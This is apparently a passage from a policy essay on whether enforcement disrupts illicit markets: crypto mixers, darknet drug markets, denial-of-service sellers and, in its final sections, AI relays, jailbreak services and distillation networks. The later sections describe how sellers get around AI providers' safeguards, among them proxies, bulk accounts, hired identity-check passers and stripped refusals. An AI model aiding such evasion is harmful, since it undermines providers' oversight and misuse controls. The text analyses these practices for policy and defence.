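In November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law applies to property, and the court held that a contract no one can alter isn't property, because nobody can own it or keep others from using it. This reasoning doesn't protect a mixer whose operator can change its code. In March 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* describes this as a result of the ruling.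 Roman Semenov, one of its founders, stayed on the sanctions list.

The US government retreated further in October 2026, when FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, withdrew a rule on cryptocurrency mixing that it had proposed in 2023, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda (FinCEN, 2026). Banks and exchanges will therefore not face the proposed special requirements for mixer transactions.

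### The developers on trial

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, another of the three founders, two days after the 2022 sanctions. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024) summarizes the court's reasoning, which makes it hard to argue in his defense that he only wrote a tool.

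Pertsev argued that he had wanted to give people privacy and that Tornado Cash's design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court replied that he and his partners had chosen that design, and that if he had wanted the power to act against criminals, he should have built it in. The judges also held that Tornado Cash itself carried out the laundering whenever it concealed the origin of stolen ether, and that its developers were responsible for how it worked.

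Pertsev's state of mind also mattered. He belonged to chat groups that discussed thefts and deposits of stolen money, yet he kept developing the mixer until his arrest. According to a translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*, he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the ether came from crime. In Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, lawyers object that the judgment does not establish what he knew at the time of each act.

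Pertsev has been out of detention since early 2025 while he prepares his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, published by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports the developers, reports that the appeal court had set no hearing date, though the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for one in 2027.

In August 2025 a New York jury found the third founder, Roman Storm, guilty of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Foley & Lardner, *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*). Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. His lawyers argue that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it (DeFi Education Fund, 2026). Prosecutors claim that he profited from money laundering, while the defense says it was lawful to work on a mixer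 that never holds its users' coins (yyctrader, *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*).

In March 2026 prosecutors said they would retry Storm on the two undecided charges. The judge later moved the retrial to April 26, 2027, and Storm's request for acquittal was still pending in late August, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Congress may change the law before the retrial. Crypto Valley Journal mentions a bipartisan bill from February 2026 that would protect software developers from prosecution.

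The appeals ruling on sanctions doesn't settle either prosecution. Pertsev's case falls under Dutch law, and Storm's case concerns what he agreed to do, not whether the contracts are property. Storm's prosecutors also stress that even after the founders lost control of the contracts, they kept running the website that most people used to reach them.

### Do the same arguments fit open-weight models?

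Defenders of open-weight models can argue, much as the mixers' developers do, that nobody can recall published code and that its authors don't control what strangers do with it. On this view, the law should pursue people who use the code to run services or commit crimes, not its authors.

Published AI models are harder to recall than Tornado Cash because a private copy of a model works without a website, an exchange or a block builder, while every mixer transaction has to pass through other people's machines. Still, taking published files off a site can make them harder to find, as it did with Civitai's models of real people. Publishers can also stop adding improvements, as the Dutch judges thought Pertsev should have done.

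Authors usually lack control over what they have published, but before publication they choose what to release and with what safeguards. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, a hobbyist who strips out a model's refusals would be in a worse legal position than the company that trained it, because the company built in a barrier, however weak, and the hobbyist deliberately removed it.

Even so, a court would find it harder to convict the hobbyist than Pertsev. Hiding the origin of stolen money is itself a crime, so the judges could treat each run of the mixer's code as an act of laundering. By contrast, when a model explains how to write malware, somebody still has to use the answer. Tools that make child abuse images are closer to the mixer, because producing the image is itself a crime. The hobbyist may also not know that anyone is misusing his model, since the most common use seems to be role-play,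 whereas Pertsev read about particular thefts.

Developers may be liable for code they published even if they have no control over it and nobody can recall it. Section 1201 and Britain's offense on intimate image generators already hold some software suppliers responsible. American courts treat source code as speech, but that protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas in it. Model weights may get less protection than ordinary source code because nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation.

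Exempting authors can also leave nobody to prosecute. No one operated Tornado Cash's contracts, and its worst users were North Korean hackers beyond the reach of American or Dutch police. AI models often have an operator, such as a company that hosts an uncensored model for paying customers, but there is no separate operator when an attacker runs the model at home.

Judith de Boer, Pertsev's appeal lawyer, objects that nobody blames a car manufacturer when a robber escapes in one of its cars. She also asks whether someone who can't change his code should answer forever for what other people do with it. The car comparison is weak if the Dutch court was right that Tornado Cash was built in a way that suited criminals. Her second objection is harder to answer, since more crimes can follow every year even if the author does nothing more. One solution is to judge authors only by what they knew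 and did up to when they last released or promoted the code. That would protect most people who publish general-purpose models, but not someone who advertises an edited version for fraud.

Mixers and models differ most in how much each user depends on the others. If sanctions drive away 720 of a mixing pool's 1,000 depositors, an observer guessing at random which depositor made a withdrawal has a 1 in 280 chance of being right, up from 1 in 1,000. If law-abiding users leave first, the remaining withdrawals also look more suspicious. Sanctions can therefore weaken a mixer even for criminals who ignore them, although the program stays the same.

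Unlike a crypto mixer, a private copy of a model doesn't need other users to work well. If everyone else stopped using an uncensored version of Qwen, the last user would get the same answers as before, though she would lose the help of other hobbyists, and perhaps newer models if nobody published them. A ban could therefore remove models from download sites and scare off novelists and security researchers without making the copy on an attacker's computer any less useful.

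## Darknet markets and what happens after a takedown

Darknet markets are websites for trading drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods. People reach them through Tor, a network that hides the location of both the visitor and the site. These markets depend on their users even more than crypto mixers do, because buyers and sellers come to find each other. Police have closed many of them since 2013. Buyers leave reviews and pay in cryptocurrency, so researchers can measure this trade before and after a closure much better than they can measure street dealing.

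### What a market provides

When someone buys ecstasy from a stranger online, the seller could take the money and send nothing, or the buyer could receive the drugs and refuse to pay, and neither can go to court. Darknet markets solve this by holding the buyer's payment in escrow until the buyer confirms that the drugs have arrived. If the two disagree, the market's staff decide who gets the money. The buyer then leaves a review, which helps later customers choose a seller. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) describes these sites as platforms for managing risk that usually sell no drugs themselves.

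The website is the easiest part of a darknet market to replace. Sellers take months to earn several hundred good reviews, and buyers need a reason to believe that a new market won't steal their money. If police can make people doubt the next market as well as the one they closed, they do more lasting damage than by seizing a server.

Market operators often close their own sites and keep the money in escrow, which is called an "exit scam". *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) counts 12 exit scams, nine police raids and three voluntary closures among the 24 closures it studied. Some markets advertise a safer kind of escrow, in which two of the three parties must approve each payment. Evolution claimed to offer this, but the feature didn't work as intended and few people used it. In March 2015 its operators disappeared with the escrow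 money.

### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, opened in February 2011. Soska and Christin estimated sales on Silk Road and its successors by repeatedly copying the markets' pages and counting each review as a sale at the listed price. By 2013 Silk Road had around 1,400 sellers and sales of about $300,000 a day.

American authorities closed Silk Road in October 2013 and arrested its founder. Many sellers moved to two smaller competitors, which both closed within weeks, one apparently in an exit scam. Former Silk Road staff and sellers had opened Silk Road 2.0 by early November, and by late January 2014 total sales were far higher than before the seizure. The researchers have no sales data for the weeks around the seizure, so they can't show how far sales initially fell.

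A large theft from Silk Road 2.0 then drove customers away from that site until April, but its competitors didn't suffer, because people had lost confidence only in that market. Larger shocks, such as the seizure of Silk Road, changed what people bought. Cannabis rose to as much as half of all sales, possibly because the penalties for it are lighter, and the mix of products took two to three months to return to normal.

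In November 2014 police in the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five markets, three of which the police had closed. They found that sales, estimated from reviews, fell for about nine weeks and then rose well above their earlier level.

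The two surviving markets, Agora and Evolution, also lost sales during those nine weeks, although the police hadn't acted against them and their competitors' customers needed somewhere else to buy. The operation seems to have frightened people who weren't its targets. Drug prices stayed steady even though selling had become riskier.

Four weeks later, 6% of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets were selling on Agora or Evolution, and after 12 weeks 8% were. Among dealers already on the surviving markets, 75% were still selling after four weeks. The 8% is a minimum, because the researchers could only recognize dealers who kept a similar name, and they didn't check other markets. Their data also came from incomplete copies of the sites, so the general trends are more reliable than the figures for any one week.

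### Running Hansa in secret

In 2017 the police deliberately tried to damage trust in darknet markets. Dutch investigators had found the servers of Hansa, a mid-sized market, and German police arrested its administrators. The Dutch police then ran the site for 27 days instead of closing it. They turned off the encryption of customers' private messages, which let them read the postal addresses in new orders.

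In early July, while the Dutch police were running Hansa, the FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest market at the time. The FBI said nothing about its role, so users didn't know what had happened, and many moved to Hansa. On July 20 the Dutch police closed Hansa too and revealed that they had been running it. They had watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to Europol figures in IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018).

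After an ordinary seizure, users can move to another market. The Hansa operation made moving dangerous, because the police might also be running the new market. It also made it risky for sellers to take their reputations with them. Sellers prove who they are with a PGP key, a pair of codes that lets them sign messages in a way that others can check but not forge. A seller who uses his old key on a new market keeps his reviews, but also links himself to whatever the police learned about him on Hansa.

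Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for this effect among 220 sellers who registered on the rival Dream Market in July and August 2017. About half had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both. (The paper's text gives 40% for AlphaBay, but its chart and its count of 131 sellers with a known past fit 50%.) The other 40% had no traceable history. Some were probably beginners, and others may have been experienced sellers who gave up their names, keys and reviews to start again. The number of sellers without a history kept rising after the police revealed that they controlled Hansa, while arrivals from Hansa stopped.

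Van Wegberg and Verburgh's evidence is too weak to support their view that the operation shows the first signs of a "game-changing" intervention. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have appeared on Dream Market anyway. Two thirds of the 131 sellers with a known past took no visible precautions, and the study ends within about six weeks of Hansa's closure. The operation also raised a moral problem, because the police ran a site where people bought dangerous drugs for almost a month.

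### Who moves after a closure

ElBahrawy and colleagues tracked payments rather than sellers' names, using Chainalysis records of 133 million Bitcoin transactions connected with 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. After a closure, total trading volume dropped and then recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three.

Five days after a typical closure, 85% of the expected number of returning users were trading on another market. That figure covers only people who trade often, and about 38% of all users in the data made a single transaction. Users who moved had traded a median of about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as those who didn't. A closure therefore drives away many occasional customers but few of the people who account for most of the trade.

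The users who moved also tended to choose the same market. In the first week, an average of 66% of them went to one market, usually the largest one left. This helps the trade recover because buyers and sellers can find each other again without agreeing on a meeting place. Police can also predict where users will go next, and they exploited this in the Hansa operation.

The average recovery time of nine days is compatible with the nine weeks after Operation Onymous, because the average covers 24 closures, many of them small markets or exit scams, while Onymous closed several markets at once and came with arrests. The low share of dealers who reappeared after Onymous is also compatible with the 85%, because a dealer who changes his name disappears from a study that tracks names but may still appear in one that tracks payments.

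### Hydra, Archetyp and Telegram

The best evidence that a takedown can have a lasting effect comes from Hydra, a Russian-language market that German police closed in April 2022 (unrelated to the small Hydra market closed in Operation Onymous). The Russian-language market had handled about $5 billion over seven years. Chainalysis estimated that darknet markets and shops for stolen data took in $3.1 billion in 2021 and $1.5 billion in 2022. Darknet markets had recovered to about $2 billion by 2024, still well below the peak. Some trade may have moved to cryptocurrencies that are harder to trace, which would make the loss look larger than it was. But Hydra was so dominant that its customers had no comparable market to move to.

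Archetyp was a more typical case. It had over half a million users and more than 17,000 listings when European police closed it in June 2025, arrested eight suspects and froze €7.8 million. Fares describes in *an archetypal drug market* how sellers reappeared on forums within hours and used their PGP keys to prove their identity. Within 48 hours, fraudsters had opened a fake "Archetyp V2", and others posed as well-known sellers. Many customers moved to a market called Abacus, which couldn't handle the traffic. It vanished within weeks, probably in an exit scam, so some of those customers may have lost their money.

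Fares thinks police should concentrate on what helps users regroup, such as the discussion forum Dread. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found that Dread's fraud communities stayed active from 2018 to January 2026 with no long silences, while many markets opened and closed. They also found that 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments. Losing these users would hurt the forum, but police can't seize the PGP keys that sellers keep on their own computers.

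The largest illicit marketplaces now operate on Telegram instead of Tor. They are Chinese-language "guarantee" markets, which provide escrow for merchants selling money laundering and other services to scammers. Huione Guarantee, the biggest, processed $27 billion between 2021 and 2025, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. In May 2025 Telegram removed the channels of Huione and its competitor Xinbi.

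Much of the trade moved to a third market, Tudou Guarantee. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that Tudou's daily income rose almost 70-fold and that Huione had encouraged its merchants to go there. Huione had bought 30% of Tudou before the ban, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare, so it profited from the trade that moved there. Tudou's monthly turnover reached $1.1 billion, about four fifths of Huione's earlier $1.4 billion.

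After Telegram removed its channels, Xinbi opened new ones. Xinbi and Tudou were both still trading on Telegram in early January 2026, as Schneier (2026) notes in *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*. Tudou has since collapsed as well, and Xinbi now handles $35 million a day, according to the British think tank RUSI. That is more than 100 times Silk Road's daily sales, though Xinbi's figure includes laundered money. Telegram is a chokepoint for these markets because it can delete any channel it chooses, but a single round of removals achieved little because the company let the replacements grow.

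### Denial-of-service sellers

A "booter" is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock a person or website offline by flooding them with traffic. It is the closest precedent for a cheap criminal AI subscription. Customers pay about $10 to $20 a month and need no technical skill. They are often teenagers trying to beat an opponent in an online game, and many wrongly believe the service is legal.

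Researchers count the attacks with decoy servers that booters mistake for machines they can use. Many booters also publish their own totals. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used these counts to estimate how many attacks there would have been each week without police action, given the season and the existing trend. This makes their results stronger than comparisons of sales before and after a closure, although another event in the same week could still distort their estimates.

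*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a larger campaign. In December 2022 American authorities seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and police arrested seven people. A second round followed in May 2023.

| Action | Estimated change in attacks | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
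| UK police run warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth in attacks on UK targets stops | About as long as the adverts ran | Collier and colleagues |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 48 booters, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
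| Seizure of 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

The longest drop followed the closure of a place where customers found and compared sellers, and it didn't require closing any booters. Taking down the largest booter had a much shorter effect and seems to have provoked revenge. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled for four weeks.

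The estimate that attacks fell for 10 weeks after the December 2018 seizures may be too generous. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues say this study found a smaller drop, perhaps because it didn't allow for seasonal changes. The 2022 figures have a similar weakness, since attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

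The court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell by 40% for eight weeks around one sentencing in October 2018, but the size of the drop varied greatly between countries. Other events may also have disrupted the market at the same time. According to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite, high-profile sentences may even have increased sales on drug markets.

The adverts were the cheapest measure. Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds showing a warning to people in the UK who searched Google for booters. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American ones kept rising. The adverts probably deterred newcomers but had little effect on regular customers, because the number of attacks levelled off but didn't fall. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

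The 2022 seizures show that a market can recover even when most of the closed businesses don't. Of the 48 booters seized, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, usually at an almost identical address and half of them within 19 hours, but they had 80–90% fewer visitors than before. The total number of attacks recovered anyway, partly because new booters opened. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both rounds of seizures.

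By May 2023 the operators had learned to prepare for seizures. All 11 booters seized in that round came back, nine of them for the second time. The first round may have removed the least committed operators, leaving those hardest to discourage. In slides on their study, Collier and colleagues suggest that police target the people who manage the servers, because the work is tedious and low-status.

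Payment companies have also hurt booters. After PayPal closed accounts linked to them, only 11% of PayPal customers at vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin. vDOS still probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

### Are takedowns futile?

People who consider takedowns futile make three claims, each partly true: users quickly move to another market, they learn to trust it, and they soon trade as much as before.

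Bitcoin records show that frequent traders move quickly after a takedown. Occasional customers often don't, and most visitors to a closed booter didn't follow it to its new address. The claim that trade moves elsewhere is weakest when a market has no close competitor, as with Hydra, and strongest when its owners have already prepared a replacement, as Huione's had.

Trust takes longer to recover. It returned within two or three months after the shocks of 2013 and 2014, and PGP keys now let sellers take their reputations to a new market. But a seller who fears that the police have his records may have to abandon that reputation, and a buyer who switches markets in a hurry may end up on a fake site.

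Trade volume usually recovers after a takedown, and this is the strongest part of the argument against takedowns. But if the trade would otherwise have grown, a return to the old level is still a loss. Even a full recovery doesn't bring back the sales missed in the meantime.

Suppose a drug trade is worth $1 million a day, a takedown cuts it in half, and it recovers steadily over nine weeks. The shortfall averages $250,000 a day for 63 days, which adds up to about $15.8 million, or 4.3% of a year's trade. If the recovery takes nine days instead, the loss is $2.25 million, or 0.6%. Some customers would buy from a street dealer or wait, so the reduction in drug use would be smaller.

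A loss of 4% may justify an operation that also produces arrests and evidence, but it won't end the trade. In theory, police could keep the trade 25% lower all year by repeating the operation every nine weeks. The booter seizures of May 2023 suggest this wouldn't work for long, because the second round had almost no effect.

### What this means for AI sellers

Nobody has measured the effect of a takedown on AI sellers this carefully, so any prediction has to rely on the sellers' similarity to booters and drug markets. Relays and jailbreak services can reopen at least as easily as booters because their software is free to copy and relays can buy new accounts from many merchants.

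Fraud is already so common among jailbreak services that buyers have little trust for the police to destroy. A seller with a bad reputation loses almost nothing by choosing a new name. But his customers may struggle to find him again, and the next service they try may be a fraud. Closing a service could therefore deter beginners, who are its most likely customers, more than it hurts the operator.

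Large relays have more to lose from a takedown. Their customers pay in advance, so a sudden closure costs those customers money, as an exit scam would. If closures became common, customers would probably keep smaller balances, leaving operators less cash to buy accounts. Small resellers who deal with customers in private chat groups would be harder to disrupt, because they can send everyone a new address within minutes.

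AI buyers also have substitutes that drug buyers lack. Someone who loses a jailbreak service can download an uncensored model for free, so a takedown might permanently reduce sales without reducing misuse. A programmer who loses a relay can switch to a cheap Chinese model and keep working. That would satisfy a company that only wants to keep people in China off its servers. Relay customers who insist on Claude are more like the frequent traders on darknet markets and would probably find another relay.

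The HackForums result suggests that closing the directories and price-comparison sites for relays could have a longer effect than closing individual relays. Closing them would work best on newcomers, since regular customers already know where to buy. Police search adverts would also work best on newcomers, and could truthfully warn people looking for WormGPT that they are likely to be cheated. A legal warning would be less effective against relays than against booters, because many relay customers are only breaking a company's terms. Those customers might worry more about a warning that the operator can read their code and may be selling them a weaker model.

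Police could also copy the Hansa operation by secretly running an AI service and watching for requests that describe a planned crime. If they ran a relay, however, most of the traffic would be the private work of programmers and students who aren't suspected of anything. Running a working jailbreak service would force them to either help criminals or refuse and expose the operation.

A fake shop would avoid both problems. Before the 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, although interest faded after roughly a week. The same trick might work better with jailbreak services, because customers would struggle to tell a police site from an ordinary scam.

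## Identity checks and monitoring by AI providers

AI companies can act against relays without waiting for the police, because every request to a closed model passes through their servers. Qian considers Anthropic the strictest about location. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its country ban to foreign firms with Chinese owners, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for photo identification and a selfie. Updated rules that took effect on November 12, 2026, base access on a user's location and a company's ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

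These controls hurt different sellers. One way to compare them is by their effect on the lowest price a relay can afford to charge.

### A relay's price floor

Suppose a relay spends A dollars to get an account, and the account yields tokens with a list price of V dollars before the provider bans it. The relay loses money if it sells those tokens for less than A/V of the list price. In an invented example where A is $2 and V is $200, the relay breaks even at 1% of the list price. If A is $30 and V is $50, it has to charge at least 60%, and a 40% discount may not be worth the risk to customers of getting a weaker model or exposing private code.

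A is the total cost of an account, including a phone number, a payment card, any subscription fee, someone to pass an identity check, and failed attempts. If each attempt costs $10 and one in three succeeds, A is $30. V depends on how much free credit or flat-rate use comes with the account and how soon the provider closes it.

The formula leaves out the cost of servers and staff, which pushes prices up. It also leaves out any income from selling customers' logs or substituting cheaper models, which would let a relay sell below the floor. It doesn't apply to a relay that pays the list price for every token, since it has no discount to pass on.

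The same identity check can hurt one seller much more than another. Suppose a check adds $30 to the cost of every account. The floor rises from 1% to 16% for a relay that gets $200 of free credit from a $2 account, but only from 10% to 11.5% for one that gets $2,000 worth of use from a $200 subscription. Faster bans hurt both relays because they reduce V, and halving V doubles the floor.

The owner of a stolen key has already passed the checks and pays for the tokens, so A is only what the seller paid for the key. For a $5 key, the floor is 5% if the owner has capped spending at $100, and 0.02% if there is no cap and the bill reaches $25,000, as the software architect's did.

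| Control | Effect on the floor | Sellers it hurts most | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country block | None; it sends customers to relays | None | Shuts out residents of blocked countries |
| Ownership rule | Almost none | Few; its targets are companies using Claude themselves | Shuts out foreign firms with Chinese owners |
| Phone and card checks | Raise A slightly | Those who collect free credits | Trouble for people without an accepted card |
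| Photo ID and selfie | Raises A | Those who collect free credits | Loss of privacy, wrongful exclusion |
| Misuse monitoring | Lowers V | Large account networks | Blocks on some harmless requests |
| Account bans | Lower V | Anyone who pools accounts | Mistaken bans |
| Spending caps | Lower V | Sellers of stolen keys | Interruptions when use grows suddenly |
| Revoking leaked keys | Lowers V | Sellers of keys found in public code | Software stops until the owner replaces the key |
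| Restricted access to cyber abilities | None; it keeps the product off the market | Those who supply hackers | Delay or refusal for security researchers |

### Blocks by country and owner

A country block checks a visitor's internet address against a list of supported places. It stops people who are unwilling to use a VPN, but it also creates much of the demand for relays. 钛媒体's *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans in China, describes a user who appealed after Anthropic closed his account. He got it back in 2024, but said he then dared to use only relays.

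The ownership rule targets companies that use Claude through foreign subsidiaries, and it has been hard to apply. In July 2026, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* relayed a Financial Times report that Ant Financial and other Chinese companies had used workarounds to access Claude Code. The alleged workarounds included overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, and VPNs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic now asks some organizations for a legal name, address and registration number, which identify a company but don't by themselves show who owns it.

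Still, a large company has more reason to comply once Anthropic notices it than an anonymous relay does, because it has a reputation and foreign contracts to protect. The ownership rule also hurts firms that follow it honestly. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese majority owner, for example, can't use Claude even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

### Phone and card checks

Opening a Claude account has required a phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address. Sellers in China supply all three, and software automates much of the process. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group linked to China that tried to use a publicly available program that claimed to register premium AI accounts, pass the text-message check and immediately cancel the subscription. These checks therefore do little to hinder a seller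 who works in bulk.

The card check may also be getting weaker. In October 2026, 钛媒体 reported that Claude's payment page offered UnionPay, China's main card network, and listed China as a billing region, even though Anthropic hadn't opened Claude to China.

Payment companies can judge a new account by comparing it with sign-ups elsewhere. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said in May 2026 that one in six new sign-ups at AI companies came from people trying to steal tokens (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft*). Stripe sells a tool that scores new accounts by internet address, email domain and device. At one client that blocked suspicious accounts, the share of sign-ups who became paying customers rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3.

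That change implies that far more than one in six of this client's sign-ups were fraudulent. Out of every 100 sign-ups, four used to pay. If those four are now a third of the total, only 12 sign-ups are left and the tool has removed 88. But the tool may have wrongly rejected some honest people among the 88, and Stripe has a commercial interest in making it look effective.

Other start-ups have stopped offering free trials. This lowers V to almost nothing for anyone collecting free credit, and it requires no personal data. But it also denies honest newcomers a trial, and a young company may need those trials to grow.

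### Photo identification

Anthropic hired the company Persona for the April 2026 check. A user holds a passport, driver's license or national identity card up to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out scans, photocopies and digital IDs. Anthropic checks only some people, for example when they want certain features or during what it calls routine integrity checks. Qian could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering an identity check.

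OpenAI introduced an ID check in April 2025 for organizations that wanted API access to its most advanced models. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, so a seller couldn't quickly verify many accounts with the same ID.

A photo check can show that a document looks genuine and that its holder is present, but not who will use the account later. Sellers have therefore looked for real people as well as fake documents. Qian writes that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass checks in person, though her evidence is informal conversations and desk research.

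*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) describes a viral post by a man who claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometers across Indonesia, from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass Claude's identity check. Nobody has confirmed that he completed any deals, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts in Indonesians' names, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $49 to $336) depending on the plan. The sellers did not guarantee that the accounts wouldn't be banned later.

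These prices give a rough idea of A, although they include the seller's profit and probably a subscription. A relay charging a tenth of the list price would need $490 worth of tokens from a $49 account to break even, and $3,360 worth from a $336 account. A heavily used subscription might provide that much, but an account with a few dollars of free credit could not.

Forged documents seem to work less well. Members of Chinese forums complain about the quality of AI-generated IDs and warn that the sites selling them may keep the buyer's photo. Persona studied more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected for signs of fraud in the first half of 2026, across many industries, and found that about 77% didn't involve AI-generated images. These figures cover only the attempts Persona caught, and a villager who shows his own face and ID card gives the software nothing fake to detect.

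### Monitoring and bans

Once accounts are open, a provider can look for patterns across them that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Some of the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Request metadata let Anthropic trace the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

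The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, whose networks Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with other customers' ordinary requests to make the distillation harder to spot. Anthropic admits that bans alone don't stop these networks: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

Replacing 20,000 accounts would still cost $40,000 at $2 each, or $980,000 at $49 each, the lowest price HK01 found for an account in an Indonesian's name. A network that had to replace all of them every month at the higher price would need to sell a great many tokens to stay in business. But sellers pay that price only for accounts that face a photo check, and these networks also reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, where customers may not face Anthropic's check.

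OpenAI and Google have found similar evasion. According to TechInformed, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using third-party services to hide where its requests came from. Google closes accounts it links to abuse, and its threat analysts recommend that providers study network data associated with relay software. Looking for the relay itself can work even when each customer's requests seem innocent, but it could also flag a company that uses the same software to manage its own employees' access.

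In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This reasoning is the working Claude writes out before it answers, and distillers want it more than the answers themselves. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes how the system works. New API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with the latest models, which had been a way to draw the reasoning out. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, blocks other attempts. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for many of the requests it blocks.

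The defenses reduce but don't eliminate an account's value to a distiller, and they hardly change its value to a programmer, who only wants working code. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a software repair benchmark, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning still scored 71.8%.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. That can still be long enough to make money. Emily Sands of Stripe told Roberts that token thieves use automated agents to spend an account's credit within minutes. Limiting a new account's usage in its first hour would reduce V even when the ban comes late, but it would also slow honest customers who start with a big project.

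The total number of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but a seller who opens five new accounts for each one he loses would add to that total while keeping all his customers.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). 钛媒体 puts that at about $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and assumes that much of it came from Chinese users. But Anthropic's estimate covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how much came through relays. Strict enforcement is still expensive for the company, which warned investors that it could slow growth.

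### Spending caps and leaked keys

Monitoring is harder when the account is genuine. A thief with a stolen key or session token looks at first like the real customer, and may use a proxy to appear to be in the same place. Some providers let customers cap spending on a key and restrict its use to their own internet addresses. An address restriction would have prevented strangers from using many of the 24 working keys that Okta found, but it suits a company with fixed offices and servers better than a programmer who works from cafés.

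Automatic revocation deals with API keys that programmers publish by accident. GitHub scans public code for strings that look like keys and alerts the companies that issued them. Anthropic deactivates Claude keys it learns about this way, and OpenAI may also disable keys it finds in public. This can make a key useless before many thieves find it. The owner's software stops working until he installs a new key, but he would have had to replace the exposed one anyway. The scan doesn't help with keys that malware copies from a private computer, because those never appear in public code.

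Session tokens need a different defense. A browser can tie a token to one device so that a copy won't work on another. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to support it too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage.

### Restricted access to cyber abilities

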